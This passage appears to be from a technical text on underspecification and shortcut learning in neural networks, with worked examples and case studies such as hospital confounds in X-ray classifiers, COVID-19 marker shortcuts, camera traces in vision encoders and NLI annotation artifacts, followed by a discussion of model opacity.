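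They also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models did worse and differed more from one another. In two models that differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. Both models relied on the hospital's test schedule, but to different extents. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the held-out test, so relying on the schedule was not necessary.

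Changing the seed explores only a small part of the Rashomon set, so D'Amour and colleagues think their results underestimate how much models with nearly equal performance can differ.

### Recent evidence on near-equal models

The choice of training algorithm can matter more than the seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network designs with three optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes, and trained each combination 13 times. The combinations had similar average errors, and only 7 of the 66 pairs showed a statistically clear difference.

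The researchers then gave each pair of optimizers the same starting weights and the same order of examples. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer with a new seed. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The task is very noisy, and a traditional linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks. The ratios might be quite different for a task with much more to learn, such as recognizing photographs.

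Models with nearly equal loss can also make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care program. They used four methods to produce such models, including resampling the training data and shuffling its order, and had each model choose the patients with the highest predicted need. Two models' selections matched for about 95% of patients. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of the patients who qualified were not selected by any model.

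For comparison, two random selections that included equally many qualified patients agreed only about 75% of the time. That isn't a realistic target for better models, because many of those selections would require knowing in advance who would be ill. The 95% figure does show a limitation of retraining as a test, since comparing the copies won't reveal a bias they all share.

### Two features that fit equally well

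A calculation with two weights shows how gradient descent can favor one feature even when another fits just as well. Suppose every target $y$ is either 1 or −1. The first input equals the target, $x_1 = y$, and the second is four times the target, $x_2 = 4y$. The model is a weighted sum, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

On the training data the output is $(w_1 + 4w_2)\,y$, so the model fits perfectly whenever $w_1 + 4w_2 = 1$. Two solutions are the weights (1, 0), which use only the first input, and (0, 0.25), which use only the second. There are infinitely many others, and they all give the same results on held-out data from the same source.

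Now start both weights at zero and use half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is the error times its input, which gives −1 for the first weight and −4 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves the weights to (0.01, 0.04). Every later step has the same proportions because the second input is always four times the first. The weights therefore stay in the form $(t, 4t)$ until $t + 16t = 1$, and training ends at

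$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{17}, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{4}{17}$$

The first input contributes 1/17 of the output and the second contributes 16/17. A larger input makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight, so its scale affects the output twice. For a new example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -4$, the output is 1/17 − 16/17 = −15/17, and the second input determines its sign.

This solution has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.059, compared with 0.0625 for (0, 0.25) and 1 for (1, 0). D'Amour and colleagues use the same property of gradient descent in a mathematical analysis of networks with a random first layer. They found that two such networks could have the same ordinary test error, even though a small input shift chosen to disrupt one network tripled that network's error and hardly affected the other's.

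The result also depends on the starting weights. If they are (0.5, 0), gradient descent ends at about (0.529, 0.118). The first input now contributes 0.529 and the second 0.471, so the first determines the answer when the two point to different answers. Training never changes the part of the starting weights that doesn't affect the training outputs, which is one way a random seed can have a lasting effect.

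All of this depends on the two inputs fitting the targets equally well. Suppose instead that the first feature matches the target 90% of the time and the second 85% of the time, with independent mistakes and plenty of data. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features written as 1 or −1, there is a single best linear fit:

$$f = 0.594\,z_1 + 0.367\,z_2$$

Multiplying the second feature by four divides its best weight by four, so its contribution stays the same. The model's prediction follows the more reliable feature when the two disagree. The scale still affects how training reaches this solution, since the second feature's contribution initially grows 14 times as fast as the first's. If training stopped very early, the model would rely mostly on the second, less reliable feature.

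### Predictivity and availability

A network with nonlinear layers can rely on an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one, even when it has enough data to tell which is more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues study this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

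They generated artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left( \begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right)$$

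The predictivity of a feature is the chance that its sign matches the label. It rises with the mean $\mu$, so that a mean of 1.28 gives 0.9 and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. The covariance $\sigma_{sc}$, which they set to 0.6, makes the two values tend to err in the same direction. The network never receives these two values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

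where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ is the relative availability of the shortcut. At a ratio of 64, the shortcut's signal is 64 times as large as the core feature's. Hermann and colleagues can also make a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the network then has to undo.

Using the shortcut a little is not a mistake, because it does carry some information about the label. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the statistically best rule still gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. The researchers therefore measure how far a network departs from that rule. They test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and compare its decisions $\hat{y}_i$ with the signs of the two features. With decisions written as 1 or −1, the score is

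$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big| \right)$$

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best rule.

Each network trained on 3,200 examples, and the team averaged the results over 10 runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. With a high enough availability ratio, they could favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut had 0.85 and the ratio was 64. The bias increased as the researchers added layers.

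They tested the effect of nonlinearity with both predictivities at 0.9 and a ratio of 32. Networks using ReLU or tanh, both nonlinear functions, were more biased than otherwise identical linear networks. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce bias, while linear models had relatively little. The linear result agrees with the 90% and 85% calculation, in which scale made no difference to the best linear fit.

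In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colors carried the shortcut and core values, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. They sized the shapes to make the availability ratio 4, and the network favored the circle even when it was less predictive. They found a similar effect in composite photographs of birds, where the background influenced the network more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the network more accurate on birds in front of misleading backgrounds.

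### Why nonlinear networks might favor available features

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel. When a network is extremely wide, each weight barely changes during training, and the network behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. Its prediction for a new input combines the training targets according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. The kernel can be broken down into basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast training fits it.

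The researchers calculate how sensitive the network's prediction is to a small rescaling of each feature. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be each feature's scale multiplied by its mean, and let $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ be the two sensitivities. For a network with one ReLU layer,

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\, s_1^8 s_2^8}{\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2\right)^{9}}\,\left(s_1^2 - s_2^2\right)$$

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean. If two features are equally predictive, this is always the one with the larger scale. If their predictivities are 0.9 and 0.85, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

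The proof covers only two-layer networks of unlimited width, assumes that examples within each class vary very little, and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two features' sensitivities are identical for the first eight derivatives of the measure and differ only at the ninth, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The proof doesn't justify the paper's statement that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures".

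For linear networks the difference in sensitivity is always zero, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that such networks are unbiased. But their measure detects only changes in the shape of the prediction, and rescaling a feature changes only the prediction's overall size. When the two features are equally predictive, their linear formula gives the same split as the two-weight example, with 16/17 of the output coming from the larger input. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than their theorem that linear networks are less prone to shortcuts.

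*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), a later paper, questions the assumption of small spread. It studies linear networks trained on clustered data. Most of the examples are in clusters where the shortcut gives the right answer, and a few are in clusters where it doesn't. Lim, Kim and Moon prove that directions pointing toward larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

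These directions can also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centers are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data gets a final weight of

$$w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, which are almost equal. The lasting imbalance depends on the examples being spread out, as they are in real data, and an analysis that assumes very little spread would miss it.

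Lim and colleagues use this result to dispute the explanation of Puli and colleagues (2023), who attributed shortcuts mainly to cross-entropy training pushing the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Lim and colleagues show that strongly penalizing this effect gives the same boundary as training with squared error, which still favors the larger clusters.

They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on two photograph datasets and found that the shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's own predictions, so the match does not independently predict which shortcut a network will learn. They warn that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

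### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Shah and colleagues (2020) had already studied simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features in preference to complex ones. According to *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), Shah's group measured simplicity by the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one segment, while a feature whose values alternate between classes in several bands needs more.

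Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) used the term gradient starvation for cases where a network learns some predictive features during training and fails to learn others. The gradient formula $p - y$ suggests how this can happen. At the start, a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every example has an error of 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.98, the error is 0.02. Any feature the network hasn't learned then gets a gradient only 1/25 as large, even if it predicts the answer better.

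Simplicity bias concerns the shape of the rule a network learns, while gradient starvation concerns how learning one feature reduces the error left for learning others. Availability differs from both. In the two-weight example, both inputs need only a single cut, so they are equally simple, yet the larger one dominates. Pezeshki's group measures a feature's strength, but Hermann and colleagues object that this measure mixes predictivity with availability, so a network's preference for a strong feature could reflect the feature's reliability, its ease of extraction, or both.

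### How a spurious feature slows the learning of a core feature

Qiu and colleagues measured how much a spurious feature delays the learning of a core one. Their inputs are lists of 1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of one group of entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of a different, usually smaller group and matches the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Products of more entries are harder for a network to learn, so the size of each group controls how complex its feature is.

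A two-layer network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or matched the label more often. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. The effect of $\lambda$ was small up to a threshold and then rose sharply. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$. With a limited dataset, slower learning coincided with worse final performance.

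Part of the delay follows from the average error. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, so it gives a probability of $\lambda$ to the label that this feature indicates. The error is $1 - \lambda$ in the share $\lambda$ of examples where that label is right, and $\lambda$ in the other examples. The average error is therefore $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Without the spurious feature it would be 0.5, so the gradient for the core feature is smaller by a factor of

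$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This is 0.75 when $\lambda$ is 0.75, 0.36 when it is 0.9, and 0.04 when it is 0.99. Examples in which the two features disagree become rarer as $\lambda$ rises, but they supply half of the remaining gradient.

Learning the core feature doesn't necessarily remove the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues found that largely separate groups of neurons learned the two features. When $\lambda$ was around 0.6, the spurious group faded as the network learned the core feature, but when $\lambda$ was high it persisted. To explain this, they write the network's output as a core part of strength $\gamma_c$ plus a spurious part of strength $\gamma_s$. With $\phi$ for the function that turns an output into a probability, the loss is

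$$-\lambda \ln \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda) \ln \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

For $\lambda = 0.9$, the value of $\gamma_s$ that minimizes this loss is 2.20 before the network has learned the core feature, and 1.16 when $\gamma_c$ is 3. Setting the derivative to zero gives a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 1.10, as $\gamma_c$ grows without bound, whereas Qiu and colleagues write that $\gamma_s$ goes to zero. By this calculation, the spurious part never loses more than half its original strength. For $\lambda = 0.6$, the limit is 0.20, which is consistent with the fading they observed.

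With $\gamma_c$ at 3 and $\gamma_s$ at 1.16, the network still gets the right answer when the two features disagree, but assigns it a probability of 0.86 instead of the 0.95 it would assign from the core feature alone. If the core feature is so faint in a new image that it contributes less than 1.16, the spurious feature determines the answer.

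## Spurious features: definition and documented cases

The hospital's mark counted as spurious because it correlated with disease for reasons outside the intended task. Researchers also use other definitions of a spurious feature, and these conflict on some common cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a field divided into communities that study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of those names, Clever Hans, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

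### Causes, stability and groups

Delzer and Bender use a causal definition, in which a spurious feature correlates with the answer but has no causal link to it.

Other researchers define spurious features by their stability. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, call a feature spurious if it predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so in the test data. They measure how strongly a feature $a$ goes with a class $y$ as

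$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

A value of 1 means the feature is as common in that class as in the data overall. In the invented two-hospital example, hospital A's mark is on 400 of the 450 diseased X-rays and on half of all X-rays, so the value is 0.889 / 0.5, or 1.78.

One can also define a spurious feature by comparing accuracy between groups. Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In its training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the background is spurious under this definition if accuracy differs between the groups. Researchers report the lowest of the four accuracies, called worst-group accuracy. The network that reads only hospital marks is right about most of the X-rays but wrong about every healthy patient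 at A and every diseased patient at B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Where the definitions disagree

Outside the Waterbirds dataset, a water background is real evidence of what kind of bird is in the photo. The causal definition is hard to apply here, because being a duck is part of the reason a bird is on the water, so the causal link runs only from the answer to the background. Counting every effect of the answer as spurious wouldn't solve this, because cloudy lungs are an effect of pneumonia and a diagnostic network should use them. Under the stability definition, the background is acceptable for counting birds on wild lakes and spurious in a museum. Comparing accuracy across groups would show whether the network does worse on ducks on land, although long grass might make those ducks harder to recognize anyway.

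Suppose a lender's network uses each applicant's postcode. The postcode can stand in for local unemployment, which causes people to miss payments, and for ethnicity, which the lender should not be using. It is therefore unclear whether the postcode is spurious under a causal definition. Its correlation with missed payments might hold in every city for decades, in which case it would not be spurious under the stability definition. Accuracy could also be the same everywhere. The network might be right about 90% of applicants in each of two districts, but its errors could be refusing people who would have repaid in one and lending to people who won't repay in the other.

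A third difficulty comes from medical treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to find the tubes and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Because the collapsed lung causes the tube to be there, the correlation should also hold at any hospital that treats the condition. Testing the network at a different hospital might therefore not reveal the problem. Comparing accuracy on collapsed lungs with and without tubes would reveal it, but only if someone had thought of tubes and recorded which images showed them.

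Someone must decide what a network is for before a definition based on the intended task can settle these cases. A chest tube is a spurious feature in a network for finding untreated patients, but a useful one in a network that sorts an archive by diagnosis. The stability and group definitions remain useful as tests of a trained network, and measuring the association in the training data cannot replace them. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on selected parts of ten datasets and found that weaker spurious associations in the data did not reliably lead to better worst-group accuracy.

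### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images, which it had never trained on.

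This external test first showed that the 0.931 was misleading. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals did worse in Indiana than the network trained on both, with AUCs of 0.756 for Mount Sinai and 0.725 for NIH, so the test doesn't show that combining the hospitals made the network worse. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so all of the Indiana AUCs are uncertain.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the network used the patient's hospital in its predictions. The researchers put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the two systems.

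| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates diverged, its internal score rose and its Indiana score fell. In the two most unequal sets, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, by the same calculation as in the two-hospital example. The rise in the internal scores is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals there overlap.

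A separate network, trained to identify each image's hospital system, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue but weren't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The researchers found out why only when they inspected the images by hand. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with inverted colors and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network for use in a single hospital could use these image differences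 to help predict pneumonia.

### Hip fractures and scanner models

Some of the same researchers then tested a network within one hospital system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They passed each image through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced the resulting representation to ten numbers, and trained simple models to predict 20 things from those numbers. These were fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

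All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. A model that used only the hospital's recorded procedures predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

To test whether the fracture model relied on such facts, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set by pairing each of its 207 images showing a fracture with an image without one from a similar case. If the model recognized broken bones, it should still have told the two apart.

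| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital procedures, including scanner | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Matching by age and sex would have revealed almost none of the problem.

The model was weak. It had only 572 fracture images to learn from, and the ten numbers kept just 68% of the variation in the original representation. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much stronger hip fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian images. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison images. That network had trained on twice as many images and used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint, which may have excluded marks near the edge of the image.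 The Australian data included fewer facts to match on, so the test could have missed a dependence on something unrecorded. Still, the result is good evidence that a network can diagnose fractures without relying much on the patient's circumstances.

### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then indicated the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this situation with 112,120 negative images from NIH and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites.

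DeGrave and colleagues' networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images likewise did worse on images from the original sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. To test whether the gap arose because the two collections defined COVID-19 differently, the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, and using simpler networks didn't close it either.

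Attribution maps, which score each part of an image for its effect on the output, often highlighted the letters that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. After the swap, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. The swap shows that the network used the marker, but a single pair of images can't show how often the marker decides a diagnosis.

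The external test would have missed some of the other shortcuts. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and differences in patient positioning appeared in both collections. If these features correlated with COVID-19 in both collections, a network could use them and still pass. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease explain only a minority of the networks' performance. Performance fell by half in the external test, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

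Later work confirms the general problem and suggests that careful data collection can help. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. These networks showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain other shortcuts, such as patient positioning. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models found by a review one year into the pandemic.

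A drop in performance on new data does not prove that a network learned a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two datasets from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. Changes in the patients or the disease could lower the score even if the network used no shortcut.

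### Race in medical images

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors generally cannot do by eye. The AUCs for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also did well on images from other hospitals. The researchers looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. Body mass index alone, for example, gave an AUC of only 0.55.

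Race was the fixed target in this study, so the results show that the images contain information about race and that a network can detect it. They do not show that a network trained to diagnose a disease relies on race, because that network had a different target and may have learned to ignore race. Similarly, the network that identified hospitals almost perfectly did not show that the hospital affected the pneumonia predictions. Zech and colleagues needed the experiment with unequal disease rates to show that. In the hip fracture study, the evidence of reliance came from the matched test set rather than the AUC of 1.00 for identifying the scanner.

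The race result still matters for diagnosis because if a diagnostic network relied on race, a doctor who can't tell race from an X-ray couldn't notice this by looking at the images.

### Camera traces

Some spurious features are invisible to people. Cameras differ in their lenses, sensors and software, and websites resize and compress uploaded pictures, all of which leaves slight patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for use in other tasks.

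The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read the traces from the encoders' representations. With the best encoders, the classifiers distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. In the test for camera manufacturer, the researchers covered the central 95% of each image because the subject could reveal the manufacturer. Bird photographers, for example, may prefer certain equipment. With encoders trained to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the classifiers still distinguished nine manufacturers with more than 20% accuracy, and more than 30% for some encoders, compared with 11% for guessing.

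To test whether these traces affected the encoders' usefulness, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoders had to find a photograph's partner by picking the most similar representation. They did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, and one encoder's accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The scenes were the same in both conditions, so the camera must have affected which images the encoder represented as similar.

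Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, suspected that encoders pick up these traces because some subjects go with certain cameras and settings in the training data. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, include a record of how they were taken. Among these, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens have different exposure times. In ImageNet, the type of JPEG compression is slightly related to what the picture shows. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one.

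The researchers then strengthened this association on purpose. They defined 22 types of JPEG compression, all of fairly high quality, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's type and the rest with a random type, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. As the share increased:

- the network's representations revealed more about the compression;
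- accuracy on ordinary test images fell, though only noticeably when the association was strong;
- accuracy rose on test images with the same link between class and compression.

The last two results together are typical of a shortcut. An ordinary held-out test would have shown only the improvement.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured reliance on compression more directly, by classifying each test image according to its most similar training images. In one condition, only training images from the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, only those from the incorrect classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions grew with the strength of the association between compression and class. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's manufacturer, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes. This suggests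 that the networks had learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

To test camera settings, the team trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between the settings and the subject. Stronger associations led to more interference from the type of camera and worse recognition of the subject. However, a classifier's accuracy at reading the settings from the representations did not follow a clear pattern, so the amount of camera information it could recover was partly separate from the camera's effect on the results. The three sets also contained different images, which makes this experiment weaker evidence than the JPEG compression experiment, which used the same photographs throughout.

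In ordinary training, the effects are fairly small. For a ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet, reversing the compression changed accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and changing the camera type of the wrong answers changed it by 3.5 points. Two measures reduced these differences to 0.3 and 1.6 points. The first was to randomly blur images, alter their colors or remove the color during training. The second was to add a layer afterwards, trained to hide the compression. Recognition accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The added layer also reduced sensitivity to traces it had not been trained on, such as those of the camera's manufacturer.

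The training changes alone improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues connect such gains to the network's reduced sensitivity to camera traces, but training on colorless images could help a network recognize drawings for other reasons.

### Clues in a single sentence

Text datasets also have features that nobody would notice from reading a few examples. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is performing" follows from it and "Nobody is on stage" contradicts it. The answer depends on how the two sentences are related, so the second sentence alone should be of little use for predicting it.

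In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reports that a simple classifier trained on only the second sentence was right for about 67% of examples in the SNLI dataset and 53% in MultiNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing. Workers had written a second sentence for each answer, and their wording left clues. For example, they often wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". Researchers call such clues annotation artifacts.

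Hiding the first sentence showed that the data contained clues, but not that classifiers reading both sentences relied on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested existing classifiers on the examples that the one-sentence classifier got wrong. The existing classifiers did considerably worse on these than on the full test sets, which suggests that they relied on the clues, although these examples may also be harder in other ways.

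Researchers still use MultiNLI partly because it has a known spurious feature, the link between negation and contradiction. It is one of the ten datasets with known spurious features in the 2025 study by Dharmasiri and colleagues. The usual test groups examples by whether the second sentence contains a negation, so a classifier that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will have low worst-group accuracy. The test works because someone had already identified negation as a clue and labelled the examples for it.

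## What makes a learned mapping hard to inspect

Without a lead like the negation clue, an auditor might try to find which features the network relies on by examining its weights and activations. Anyone who has the network can print all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people can't tell how an algorithm reaches its results. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), these are deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between optimization in many dimensions and the scale at which people reason.

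A hospital that buys a network for reading X-rays could face all of these problems. The manufacturer might keep the weights secret. If it released them, the hospital's doctors might not know how to read them. An engineer with the right training would still have to interpret millions of unlabeled numbers.

Burrell argued that each problem needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same idea to government oversight of AI. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent experts for people who lack technical skills. For methods that are inherently hard to interpret, it recommends switching to simpler models, even if they are less accurate. It offers less hope of reducing secrecy, because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

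*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person with the expertise to follow a network in principle may still be unable to in practice, because it has too many weights and connections.

### What "transparent" can mean

People also disagree about what an expert with full access would need to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three meanings of transparency.

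The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. ResNet-50, the image network from the retraining experiments, does about 4 billion multiplications for one picture. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 120 years.

Simpler types of model can fail this test too. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. With 20 questions per patient, anyone can follow one patient through the tree, but the whole tree can have up to just over a million (2²⁰) endpoints. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be less transparent than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

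Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A network that reads photographs fails at the first step, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing alone. Even weights with obvious meanings can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other facts the model includes. Invented figures show how this happens:

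| | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Younger people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 54 (5.4%) |

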